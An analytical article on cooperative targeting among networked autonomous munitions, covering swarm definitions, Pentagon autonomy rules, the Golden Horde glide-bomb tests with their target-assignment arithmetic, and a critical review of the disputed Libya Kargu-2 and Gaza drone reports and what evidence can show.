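# Swarming and cooperative targeting among networked autonomous munitions, and the risk of an arms race

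## What it means for weapons to share targets and act together

Networked munitions are bombs, missiles and attack drones that can send and receive data after launch. An ordinary guided weapon flies to a target someone chose beforehand and has no information about the weapons flying beside it. In some recent designs, networked weapons share sensor data and assign targets among themselves, which is called cooperative targeting. Several armed forces have tested it, and there are reports, some disputed, of its use in war.

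Weapons that coordinate faster than people can follow may speed up fighting and make its course harder for commanders to predict. Governments that fear their rivals will get such weapons first may also rush to acquire them, each treating the others' programmes as a reason to expand its own.

Most of the public argument uses the word "swarm", which has no agreed definition. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives a working definition of a swarm as several robots that coordinate their actions in pursuit of a common goal. Some experts accept a swarm of two and others want at least 40, but size matters less than whether the machines adjust their actions to one another. A salvo, by contrast, is any large number of weapons fired to arrive together, whether or not they communicate.

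### Four things that people call swarms

The simplest form is many drones launched at once. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, the chip maker Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show, a record at the time, with an external computer commanding every one. A salvo of attack drones controlled the same way can be dangerous even though the drones don't cooperate, because a defender who can engage only a limited number of targets at a time may run out of time or interceptors.

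In another arrangement, one person gives orders to a whole group of drones while software keeps them apart and on course. In a programme called CODE, run by the US military research agency DARPA, unmanned vehicles recommended actions to a human supervisor, who could approve them, refuse them or ask for more data. Observers regularly described CODE as a swarm project, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that its own manager disagreed. They compare it to a basketball team, whose members all know the plan.

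Other weapons receive target updates. The US Navy's Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile has a satellite link that lets controllers send it to a new target in mid-flight. The missile is networked, but people still choose the target, and Tomahawks do not divide tasks among themselves.

Weapons do cooperative targeting in the full sense only when they divide targets among themselves. The US Air Force tested the idea with glide bombs in a programme called Golden Horde. *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025) illustrates it with an imaginary battle between two fleets of 500 drones. A single operator runs the Blue fleet in scripted formations, and each drone attacks an enemy near it. The Red drones assess the situation jointly and assign themselves one target each.

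Coordination lets the Red side hit more targets with the same number of drones. If 500 drones each picked one of 500 targets at random, they would hit an average of 500 × (1 − (499/500)^500), or about 316 targets. About 184 would escape while others took two or three hits. An auction is one way to avoid this. Each weapon scores the targets it could reach, for example by distance and by how well its warhead suits them, and broadcasts the scores. The weapon with the best score for a target wins it and drops out, and the rest bid for the remaining targets. If defenders shoot a weapon down, the others can bid for its target again.

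Planners can avoid the same waste without a radio link by assigning each weapon its own target before launch. Cooperation therefore helps mainly when the plan no longer fits because targets have moved or some weapons have been lost. It may add very little against stationary targets such as a row of parked aircraft.

Bates and Quick would reserve the word "swarm" for groups that share one constantly updated picture and have no leader whose loss would stop them. As of August 2025, they had seen no drone swarm that met this definition. Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of software such a swarm would need, which is a reason for some caution about their definition. Groups that follow a leader drone don't meet it but do meet the looser definition of Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, so whether swarms already exist depends partly on the definition used.

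### Autonomy by function

Autonomy and data sharing are separate capabilities, and a weapon can have either one without the other. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters by itself, without needing other Harpys.

A weapon's autonomy depends on which functions it performs without a person: navigation, recognition, selection or attack. Navigation is the least contentious. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, drones in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal, but operators still picked the final target groups on their screens. Recognition means sorting what a sensor detects into kinds, such as tank or lorry, and selection means deciding which of those objects to strike. Attack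 is the final approach and detonation. If the link failed, early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target that an operator had already chosen.

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons mainly by whether an operator selects their targets. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive's examples of such groups include a particular formation of enemy tanks and a particular flotilla of ships.

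That wording affects how cooperative targeting is classified. If an officer selects a formation of ten tanks and ten munitions then divide the tanks among themselves, this can naturally be read as still semi-autonomous, because a person chose the group and the machines chose only which munition hits which tank. Just Security describes a harder case, in which reconnaissance finds a tank formation and a brigade launches a swarm at it 20 minutes later, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the weapons may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, though no revised text seems to be public yet.

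### What is left for people to do

People usually have one of three roles. An operator "in the loop" approves each strike. An operator "on the loop" supervises and can veto an attack that will otherwise go ahead. In the third role, commanders set limits before launch, such as an area, a time window and a list of permitted targets, and leave the rest to the weapons. A US Air Force definition of swarming, quoted in Geopolitical Monitor's *Warfare Evolved*, requires "an operator on or in the loop".

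The human operator's role in practice can differ from the one a manufacturer advertises. Anduril, an American weapons company, has marketed its Altius drones with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each potential target, which puts that person in the loop. Operators can also have less control than advertised. A supervisor with a veto over 100 weapons that will all strike within a minute has 0.6 seconds to consider each one, which makes the veto largely nominal.

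Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect control to move from the single machine to the group as the group grows. They describe a 2016 test in which the US military released 103 tiny drones, called Perdix, from aircraft. Planners first asked for a flight plan for every drone, but none existed because the drones worked out their paths in the air. The planners had to learn to assign a "box" of airspace instead. A playbook gives commanders somewhat more control. This is a fixed set of group behaviours, approved before launch, from which the weapons or an operator can choose.

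### Central and distributed control

Someone or something has to turn a group order into tasks for each weapon. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) lists the ways to do this from most to least centralized. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, was then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Under central control, every machine reports to one planner, which assigns each machine its tasks. The planner may sit on the ground or fly as a member of the group. Because it has all the information in one place, it can quickly find a good way to divide the targets, but communicating with every machine takes a lot of bandwidth. *Designing for Doctrine*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, also objects on military grounds that each machine needs a constant stream of specific orders, whereas Air Force doctrine favours giving a group its mission and letting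 it work out the details. A hierarchy of "squad leader" machines spreads the load, but orders take longer to reach everyone as the group grows.

Distributed control has no single planner. The machines may agree by voting or auction, which needs only modest bandwidth. They may also coordinate without messages, each reacting to what it observes its neighbours doing, much as starlings do in a flock.

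Jamming affects these arrangements differently, depending on which link it cuts. If the weapons lose contact with their human commanders but can still communicate with one another, a group that takes its targets from a planner on the ground gets no new ones. Its members can only continue with their last orders, circle or abort, as programmed. A group with distributed control can keep finding and dividing up targets, even after its commanders have changed their minds. Commanders need a working link to approve or veto an attack, so the limits set before launch are the only human control left.

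If the links between the weapons fail, the effect depends on how they coordinate. If a central planner flies with the others, losing it or losing contact with it can cripple the whole group. Designers can name a successor, such as the surviving machine with the lowest tail number, but only from machines equipped to lead. Weapons that assign targets by auction can no longer agree on assignments. As their records of which targets are taken go out of date, they begin to strike some targets twice and miss others, as they would if they chose at random. As Scharre notes, groups that coordinate by observation alone are immune to direct jamming of their communications, though not to smoke, darkness or interference with satellite navigation.

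That immunity makes the group less predictable. When Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compared control schemes, none did best on every measure. The most decentralised scheme was more robust than central control, but its operators could predict less of what it would do. Playbooks fall somewhere between, since people have written each behaviour in advance, but they work badly in situations that no written behaviour covers. Prediction is difficult because of emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that arises from interaction and that no one wrote into any single machine. Some experts think it is unpredictable by nature, while others think people can predict its simpler forms. Neither camp has a general method for deducing what the group will do from the rules each member follows.

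### From a doctrine for soldiers to a doctrine for machines

The military idea of swarming predates autonomous munitions. *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 2000), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, is mainly about human units. It divides the history of battle into four forms: the melee, in which everyone fights alone; massing in close formation; manoeuvre against a weak point; and swarming, in which small, scattered units repeatedly converge to strike from all directions. Its examples of swarming range from Parthian and Mongol horsemen to German submarine packs in the Second World War. A companion RAND study by Sean Edwards analysed ten historical cases.

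Arquilla and Ronfeldt argued that information had limited swarming, because scattered units striking together depend completely on fast, sturdy communications, whereas a crowd can fight a melee with shouts and gestures. They thought that the technology already existed in 2000, including drones, precision-guided munitions and advanced radios, and that armed forces mostly lacked the organisation and mindset. Over the following years, engineers built more of the network into the munition itself. The Block IV Tomahawk, which can receive new targets over a communications link, entered service in 2004.

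Scharre (2014), in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm*, applied the idea to robots, arguing that cooperating autonomous machines could bring greater mass, intelligence, coordination and speed to the battlefield. Scharre also argued that much of the underlying technology would be widely available, so the advantage would go to whoever first learned to use it well, and the United States should therefore move early.

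The meaning of "swarming" has changed since 2000. Arquilla and Ronfeldt's definition from that year required a network, but the network could link people. Under that definition, thirty pilots who keep in touch by radio and repeatedly bring their drones in from every side are swarming, even if the drones exchange no data with one another. In the later sense, the machines must coordinate among themselves. News reports still mix the two senses.

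### Four questions for each case

Since the label settles so little, four questions have to do its work when a government, a manufacturer or a newspaper reports a swarm.

1. What data did the weapons share? Drones that broadcast their positions to avoid collisions are cooperating only in a thin sense. To divide targets, they must also share what they have found and which of them will strike it.

2. Who or what chose the targets? A person may have picked each one, or a bounded group, or only a type of object within an area. Cooperative targeting is compatible with all of these.

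3. What could a human still stop? The answer depends on the links that were working at the time and on the seconds available, whatever the design allowed on paper.

4. How good is the evidence? A film of drones in flight does not reveal the algorithm that steers them, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that without it outsiders may be unable to tell a swarm from a large uncoordinated group. In 2019 the Turkish company STM published a video of its Kargu drones as a swarm capable of a joint strike; how the drones would communicate and navigate under attack remained unclear. Contractors also have an interest in the grander description, as Just Security points out, because it can win orders. Test records, recovered wreckage and the findings of independent investigators deserve more weight than a maker's own film.

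## Golden Horde: six glide bombs that divided targets among themselves

Golden Horde was a US Air Force Research Laboratory programme that modified existing glide bombs to exchange data after release and assign targets among themselves. The laboratory held three flight tests between December 2020 and May 2021. Golden Horde is the best documented test of cooperative targeting so far, although nearly all the documents come from the laboratory and its contractors.

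Golden Horde replaced Gray Wolf, a programme to produce a cheap cruise missile that could attack air defences in swarms. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL's New Goal* reported in June 2019 that the Air Force had stopped Gray Wolf after the first of three phases and moved the money to weapons it already owned. Brigadier General Anthony Genatempo, who then managed the service's weapons programmes, contrasted the idea with the 2018 American strikes on Syria, for which planners had given every missile a release time, a flight path and a target. Weapons that could communicate might revise such a plan in flight. If the first two destroyed their target, two more arriving four minutes later could switch to another.

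### How the bombs chose

The Small Diameter Bomb glides to its target without an engine. One version carries a laser seeker in its nose. Engineers replaced the seeker with a radio, a processor and a sensor that finds GPS jammers, as the laboratory's Colonel Garry Haase explained in AFCEA's *Air Force Advances Weapons That Collaborate*. Haase said the autonomy software originated in DARPA's CODE programme.

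After release, the bombs link up by radio and share what their sensors detect. Software compares each detection with the priorities and rules of engagement that a mission planner loaded before the flight. It then picks a behaviour from the playbook, called a "play" after the rehearsed moves of American football. The software may switch each play on or off when certain conditions hold, but the bombs can't invent a play of their own. In an example Haase gave, if a new threat outranks the current target, two weapons leave the group to attack it and the others continue.

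The last step is to match bombs to targets. The engineers who wrote the software for this step describe it in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Collaborative Weapons Work Together to Respond to Changing Conditions* (2021). Every bomb runs the software, so there is no leader whose loss would stop the group. In principle, bombs that run the same calculation on the same data will reach the same answer, so none of them has to give orders.

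The engineers first wrote their algorithms for powered drones. Because glide bombs can't hold a steady speed and height as those drones can, they were limited in how and how often they could turn. Before assigning a bomb to a new target, the software had to check that the bomb had enough range left to reach it.

### Three flight tests

In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 fighter released two bombs. They made contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer, but the software ranked the jammer below other targets and selected the two with the highest priority. Both bombs hit a failsafe point instead of those targets. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021), the team had loaded the wrong software, which kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation systems.

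Scott called this a partial success in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, but described the fault as a failure to pass target updates between the weapons. The laboratory's version is first-hand and more specific. If it is right, the weapons cooperated but the steering failed. The failsafe also worked, which may be the more reassuring result for the safety of people near the range.

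Four bombs flew with corrected software on 19 February 2021. This time a target appeared during the flight. The bombs identified it, assigned themselves to several targets and struck at coordinated times, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021).

In the last test, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, four from one aircraft and two from the other. All six joined a radio network with a ground station, which sent them the coordinates of a new high-priority target in mid-flight. The message did not specify which bombs should attack it, so the bombs determined that themselves. Two bombs struck a single target almost simultaneously, and two others hit separate targets at coordinated times. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes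 Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) describes these four strikes but does not mention where the other two bombs landed.

The results are good evidence that a small group of bombs can share data and divide targets among themselves while in flight. The laboratory also reported the failure in December, which makes its account of the later successes easier to believe. But its reports on the three tests give no miss distances, and they mention no attempt to jam the bombs' own radios or to remove a bomb from the group in flight. Georgia Tech's engineers say the group can finish its mission after losing members. That is reasonable to expect from the design, but the published results don't demonstrate it.

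### What the bombs gain by sharing

Military planners call the underlying puzzle the weapon-target assignment problem: given some weapons and some targets, which weapon should attack which target to do the most damage? Suppose that target j has a value V_j, and that weapon i has a probability p_ij of destroying it. Let x_ij be 1 if weapon i attacks target j and 0 if it doesn't, with each weapon attacking only one target. The aim is to choose the assignments that make this sum as large as possible:

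Σ_j V_j × [1 − Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij)]

The product inside the brackets is the chance that a target survives everything sent against it, if the hits are independent.

Suppose four weapons attack four equally valuable targets, and each weapon has a 0.8 chance of destroying the target it attacks. If every weapon picks a target at random, it has a 1 in 4 chance of picking any particular one, and so a 0.2 chance of destroying it. Each target survives all four weapons with probability 0.8^4, or about 0.41, so the weapons destroy an average of 4 × (1 − 0.8^4) ≈ 2.36 targets. If each weapon attacks a different target, the average rises to 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Weapons choosing at random would need eight shots to exceed that average, since seven would destroy about 3.16 targets.

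The formula also shows when two bombs should attack the same target. One bomb leaves the target a 0.2 chance of survival, so a second adds only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the chance of destruction, whereas it would add 0.8 if sent at an untouched target. Sending both at the first target is therefore better only if that target is worth more than five times as much as the alternative. The paired strike in the May test would make sense for a target that valuable.

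Bombs assigned their targets before take-off would also destroy an average of 3.2 targets, so coordinating in flight helps only when something changes. If one of the four targets drives away and a new one appears, bombs with fixed orders destroy an average of 2.4 targets and don't attack the new one. A group that can reassign the spare bomb to the new target again averages 3.2, if the bomb can glide that far.

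Genatempo gives an example of a further possible gain. Suppose that two bombs fly one behind the other and target A matters most. Sending both at A gives a 0.96 chance of destroying it and no chance of hitting B. If the second bomb attacks A only when the first has failed, and otherwise attacks B, A is just as likely to be destroyed and B has a 0.64 chance of being destroyed too. But a bomb can't report the result of its own explosion, so another sensor has to observe it, and the laboratory's accounts of the tests don't describe the bombs checking one another's results.

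Finding the best assignment also becomes harder as the group grows. Four weapons can attack four targets in 4^4 = 256 ways, and six can attack six in 46,656. For twenty of each, the number is about 10^26, so software for large groups usually computes a good assignment quickly, for example by auction, instead of searching for the best one. Georgia Tech's description does not specify which method the bombs used.

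### When the shared data are wrong

Bombs that plan from shared data can also share a mistake. If each bomb's sensor mistakes a decoy for a real target one time in ten, four bombs that judge the object independently will all be fooled only once in 10,000 cases. If all four rely on the first bomb's report, they will all be fooled once in ten. The average number of misled bombs is 0.4 either way, but bombs that rely on the same report are all misled at once. For a commander, an occasional failure of the whole attack may be worse than frequent small losses. And if the object is a civilian vehicle, a shared error could send several weapons at it.

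Later decisions can add to the damage. A jammer that stops transmitting may have been destroyed, or its crew may have switched it off. If one bomb wrongly reports it destroyed, the assignment software will send the others elsewhere, even though the software is working correctly.

Sharing can also reduce errors if the bombs compare their observations before acting. A majority vote among three independent sensors would cut the 10 per cent error rate to 2.8 per cent. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because bombs of the same design carry the same sensor and a good decoy may fool all of them. There may also be too little time to cross-check while the bombs are falling.

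In December 2020 both bombs missed their chosen targets for the same reason, a small example of how weapons with the same software can fail together. A third bomb with that software would presumably have missed as well. In May 2021 a single message from the ground redirected the group. The same link could have carried a wrong coordinate, though the laboratory's reports describe no trial with false data.

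### Did the bombs select their own targets?

The laboratory called the bombs semi-autonomous, although some official descriptions make them sound fully autonomous. Pete Crump, who led Georgia Tech's work on the autonomy, said that they performed their collaborative behaviours "without human involvement". In one of the laboratory's announcements, *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program*, Sprague (2021) wrote that the weapons can operate without direct human control but engage only targets or target groups that an operator selected during planning.

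Under the Pentagon's directive, in its 2023 wording, whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on who selects its targets. *Golden Horde Colosseum*, an undated fact sheet from the Air Force Research Laboratory, states that a human operator selects the targets or specific target groups before launch, which fits that definition. In its first announcement, the laboratory instead called the bombs semi-autonomous because they obey preset rules and use only approved plays. That reason doesn't fit the definition, because a bomb ordered to attack any radar in a given area could do both and still select its own target.

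By that standard, the target update in May 2021 is easy to classify, because the new target was sent from the ground and the bombs determined only which of them would attack it. The target that appeared during the February test is harder to classify, because the laboratory's account does not make clear whether planners had already listed it. If they had, and it came into view during the flight, a person had selected it. If the bombs recognised a type of object that nobody had individually listed, it is fairer to say that the bombs selected it.

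On balance, the reply that people had fixed the targets and the rules is persuasive for these three flights, because they took place on test ranges where staff could know what was on the ground. It is much less persuasive as a description of the technology. The same bomb with the same software could count as semi-autonomous on one mission and autonomous on the next, depending on whether planners had loaded a list of particular targets or a list of target types. An outside inspector could not tell from the hardware which list the bomb carried.

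It is also unclear what a person could have stopped. The ground link in the May test let someone send a new target, so in principle it might also have carried an order to abort, but the published reports describe no such order.

### Cancelled decoys and a simulated arena

The Air Force originally also planned to build a collaborative version of Raytheon's Miniature Air-Launched Decoy and fly it beside the bombs in a complex scenario in 2022, according to Defense News (2021). That would have tested a group of different weapons with different jobs. Haase considered this mix one of the main benefits of the technology, because a few members of the group could carry advanced sensors while others confused the defences.

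By March 2021 the laboratory had cancelled both the decoy test and the combined test, without giving a reason in its announcement. Host (2020), in *AFA 2020*, reported that the laboratory was already rethinking its approach in September 2020, before the first bomb was dropped. Congressional committees had also proposed large cuts to the programme's 2021 budget, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Authorizers Propose Reductions in Air Force Request for Golden Horde*. Money may have been a factor, but neither report connects it to the decoys.

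The laboratory turned instead to a simulation called the Colosseum. General Arnold Bunch, the head of Air Force Materiel Command, argued in June 2021 that live tests were expensive and labour-intensive, so it made sense to try ideas virtually first. Haase added that test ranges have trouble tracking many weapons at once. Both are fair points about any test of group behaviour. But the move meant that live testing stopped at six bombs, and mixed groups of bombs and decoys went untested.

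In September 2021 the laboratory and its partners announced a competition in which eight teams, called gladiators, would enter rival software. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *In the Johns Hopkins APL-Built Colosseum, Competition Spurs AI Innovation* (2021), simulated cruise missiles had to get through a regional air defence network with long- and short-range interceptors, early warning radars and jammers. The network was divided into sectors, each with its own commander. The computers could run hundreds to thousands of rounds. The minimum goal for the first event, planned for December 2021, was to get every team's software working in the simulation.

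The designers chose target assignment and route planning as tasks well suited to machine learning. That could weaken one of the laboratory's assurances about the bombs. People wrote each play in the original playbook and could read it before approving it. Software that learns its tactics over thousands of simulated battles may perform better, but a commander can't inspect those tactics in the same way. Rules of engagement could still limit which targets the bombs attack, though the group's route and timing would be harder to foresee.

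### What became of the work

The modified bombs never entered service. After the first test, the laboratory announced that it did not intend to put the technology into the Small Diameter Bomb. In June 2021, Bunch confirmed that Golden Horde would not yet become a funded procurement programme, but suggested that parts of it might go into other weapons.

In November 2022 Kristen Baldwin, a senior Air Force official, announced that Golden Horde would close in 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it would merge into a new programme for drones that accompany piloted fighters. But DefenseScoop's *AFRL's Skyborg program gearing up for final software demonstration* connected only a sister project, Skyborg, with those drones, and the remarks about Golden Horde that the magazine quoted from Baldwin concern the Colosseum. DefenseScoop's version therefore seems more likely, though some lessons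 from Golden Horde may have gone to both the drone programme and the Colosseum.

One competitor's software did get further. The *FY 2023 Annual Report* of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, lists software for coordinating large numbers of long-range weapons among ten projects that moved from prototype to a follow-on contract. Defense Daily identified the company as EpiSys Science, which had started with a $1.2 million prototype award. Defense Daily's *EpiSci 'Best in Class' in Golden Horde Colosseum, DIU Says* reported that the unit rated the company's software best in class in the Colosseum. This was progress, but small compared with the original aim of linking bombs, cruise missiles and decoys already in the inventory.

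By 2026 the idea had returned in cheap cruise missiles. Budget documents quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Going Fast to Develop 'New Class' of Low-Cost Munitions* list data links and "collaborative autonomy behaviors" among the features the Air Force wants to demonstrate in its Family of Affordable Mass Munitions. The service hopes to buy nearly 28,000 of these missiles, according to TWZ's *USAF Plans To Buy 28,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Five Years*. Neither article mentions Golden Horde, so it is only a guess that the missiles directly inherit its technology. Anduril, one of three companies with agreements to supply them, announced in July 2026 that its Barracuda-500 had already made "Networked Collaborative Autonomy flights". It is unclear from the quoted announcement whether those missiles divided targets among themselves or only exchanged data in flight.

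## Libya 2020 and Gaza 2021: the first reported combat uses

Golden Horde's bombs fell on test ranges, where staff could record what each one did, but records from combat are much poorer. Writers on autonomous weapons often cite two episodes as the first combat uses: attacks by Turkish-made drones on retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and an Israeli unit's search for rocket launchers over Gaza in May 2021. The Libyan claim is about autonomy, while the Gaza claim is mainly about coordination.

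### Two sentences in a UN report

In early 2020 forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were besieging Tripoli, the seat of Libya's UN-recognised government. Turkey sent the government advisers, air defences and drones, and on 27 March the government announced an offensive. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, described the attacks on Haftar's forces as they fell back in two sentences. It reported that convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by large armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, and mentioned other loitering munitions. The panel said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

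The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The word "or" in the first sentence leaves open which kind of weapon carried out any particular attack. The second sentence describes how the weapons were programmed, but it doesn't report a strike in which one of them chose its target without a data link to its operator. Neither sentence mentions a death.

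The phrase "significant casualties" in the panel's next paragraph is easy to misread. It refers to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, which the panel thought the drones and autonomous weapons had been very effective at defeating. Even James Vincent's otherwise careful article for The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, applies the phrase to Haftar's forces as a whole.

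The panel's label also seems to cover loitering munitions in general. The panel lists the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, among the weapons transferred to the government's side. A Harpy attack on a Pantsir's radar would fit "fire, forget and find" very well, though the panel doesn't report one.

The panel's evidence for the claim about programming is hard to identify. A single footnote covers its whole account of how the fighting changed, citing confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic. The panel also complained that Turkey had not properly answered its questions about arms supplies.

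### The Turkish account

Turkish military sources gave a different account in *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (Gürcan, 2021). They confirmed that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya multiple times, but said the drones flew themselves only as far as the target area and that operators on the ground decided on the strikes.

STM at first kept silent. According to the EurAsian Times, its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, later told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel until the drone strikes. By his account, the software only navigates and distinguishes between people, animals and vehicles. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the panel's claim. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for issuing the final order.

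STM had made bolder claims in its advertising, saying that machine learning let the drone respond to fixed or moving targets, including people. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a drone may recognise a person and still wait for an operator to authorise a strike. But the denials came from interested parties, and Demir described the procedure of Turkish forces. The panel did not specify who operated the Kargu-2s, so a Libyan crew may have worked under other rules.

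Güleryüz has since spoken much more openly. In May 2026, STM (2026) announced that 20 Kargus under one operator had shared targets in flight and attacked together with live warheads during a Turkish military exercise. Güleryüz praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". This is the company's account of what its drones could do six years after the Libyan offensive, so it is weak evidence about the software Kargus carried in 2020.

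### How the passage became a confirmed first

The panel's report is dated March 2021, but most of the coverage began in late May. According to UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, and the journalist David Hambling were the first to write about the incident. Kallenborn wrote that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case. A story carried by the public radio station WRVO (2021) quoted that sentence and noted that the panel had not explicitly reported a death.

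Other accounts were less careful. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had "attacked soldiers", and added "if confirmed" only in the next sentence. Military Africa (2021) wrote that the drone had killed a person without instructions, and attributed this to the panel. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* said the UN had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons.

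Gürcan writes that Turkey's pro-government media were delighted by the UN report and took it as proof of how far the country's arms industry had come. When STM later exhibited the Kargu at a trade show, Army Recognition's *STM showcases rotary wing kamikaze drone Kargu at ADEX* cited the UN and said the drone had attacked Haftar's forces "without command". Campaigners for a ban and the trade press were thus making much the same claim, and neither had any evidence beyond the passage in the UN report.

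### Quadcopters over Gaza

The Times of Israel reported that during the 11 days of fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, the Israeli military flew small flocks of quadcopters over southern Gaza, with each drone watching its own patch of land. When they detected a rocket or mortar launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the launch site. UAS Vision, which carries this account, also cites a report by the Israeli news site Walla that a previously secret company of the Paratroopers Brigade had used the drones dozens of times.

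Walla interviewed the company's commander, identified only as Major M. According to TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat*, the officer confirmed the use of artificial intelligence and swarm technology. TurDef also describes the drones as able to communicate with one another, pinpoint targets and direct air strikes. This is the closest to an official account, but it is second-hand and does not explain which decisions the drones made on their own.

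Israeli Military Intelligence separately called the campaign the world's "first AI war". That phrase referred at least partly to image analysis away from the drones. United With Israel's *IDF Reveals Ghost Unit Drone Swarms Pinpoint Rocket Launchers in Gaza* explains that artificial intelligence helped analysts search satellite and aerial images for launchpads. Such analysis does not make a quadcopter autonomous, but the two were easy to confuse when the same article described both.

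According to the trade publication Defense Update, the army had formed the unit by converting a mortar support company into a "seek-and-destroy" company, and Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms maker, supplied the drones and helped link them to other weapons. A summary of Eshel (2021), in *IDF Debuts Drone Swarms to Seek and Attack Hidden Targets*, gives a total of more than 30 missions and dozens of targets, with the drones checking the damage afterwards. It also dates the first mission to 6 May, four days before the fighting began, which may be a mistake.

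Defense Update's phrase "deliver precision attacks" could mean that some of the drones carried weapons. The Times of Israel gives a more specific account, in which other units did the shooting. The company may have used both methods.

Retellings abroad added a good deal to the Israeli accounts. Fox News's *Israel used swarm of drones to attack Hamas terrorists* (De Lea, 2021) followed the news with a general definition of swarms as "hundreds of drones" with emergent behaviour, although the Israeli accounts describe small flocks. International Business Times' *Future Combat* turned the search for launch sites into a hunt for the people behind the rocket attacks. The OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), an AI-generated summary, went furthest, saying that "fully autonomous" drones had attacked without human intervention after launch and killed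 numerous militants. However, ForkLog's *Israel deploys the world's first AI-guided drone swarm in real combat*, also a second-hand account, says a person gave the swarm its orders.

### The four questions

Nothing published shows that the drones in Libya shared data with one another. The "data connectivity" in the UN passage is the link between operator and munition, and the panel did not describe Kargu-2s exchanging information. STM advertised that up to 20 could work together, but that was a claim about the product, not evidence of how it was used in Libya. In Gaza, the drones' observations reached other weapons, which is the best supported part of the account. It is less clear what the drones sent to each other, since an officer could have assigned each one an area before take-off, leaving them no need to communicate. It would be much better evidence of cooperation if the others had spread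 out to cover for a drone that was shot down, but the published accounts don't mention this.

The panel's account of Libya suggests that the drones chose the targets, whereas the Turkish account suggests that their operators did. In Gaza, a rocket crew gave away its position by firing, so the drones only had to locate the launch. The reports don't identify who then approved the strike.

If Güleryüz is right, an operator in Libya could cancel an attack until the last moment, but if the drones flew without a link, nobody could recall them. The lawyer Hitoshi Nasu argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the law does not require a person to judge each attack as it happens, if commanders limit the conditions in which the drones operate. Using the drones only in areas without civilians would remove most of the risk of hitting the wrong people. But some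 retreating soldiers are wounded or trying to surrender. The law protects them too, and a drone without a link would have to recognise them by itself.

In Gaza, the unit that fired could in principle have refused, but how much this protected anyone would depend on the time it had. A crew trying to hit a launcher before it moves may have to accept the drone's coordinates without checking them.

The UN panel was independent of both sides in Libya, but readers can't examine its sources. Major M. had first-hand knowledge and an obvious interest in praising the unit. Outsiders have not been able to inspect flight logs or software from either case.

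### Why wreckage and video prove so little

A one-way attack drone destroys much of the evidence when it explodes. The surviving pieces may identify the model and perhaps the shipment, and may include a camera and a processor able to run recognition software. But a remotely piloted Kargu-2 has those parts too, since its operator needs the camera and the drone uses image processing to follow a target. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

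Video has the same weakness. If an investigator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a drone selected its own target, a video that would look the same whether a person or the software made the choice should not change that estimate. Footage from the drone's camera may show a box drawn around a soldier, but this only means software was tracking the soldier, and an operator may have picked that soldier a moment earlier.

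Radio recordings are somewhat better evidence. A live video link and steering commands would suggest that someone was flying the drone. A lack of radio signals would be ambiguous, because some drones can finish an attack on a target that a person chose before the link failed. The panel reported that the government's side in Libya used heavy jamming, so a lost link would not have been surprising.

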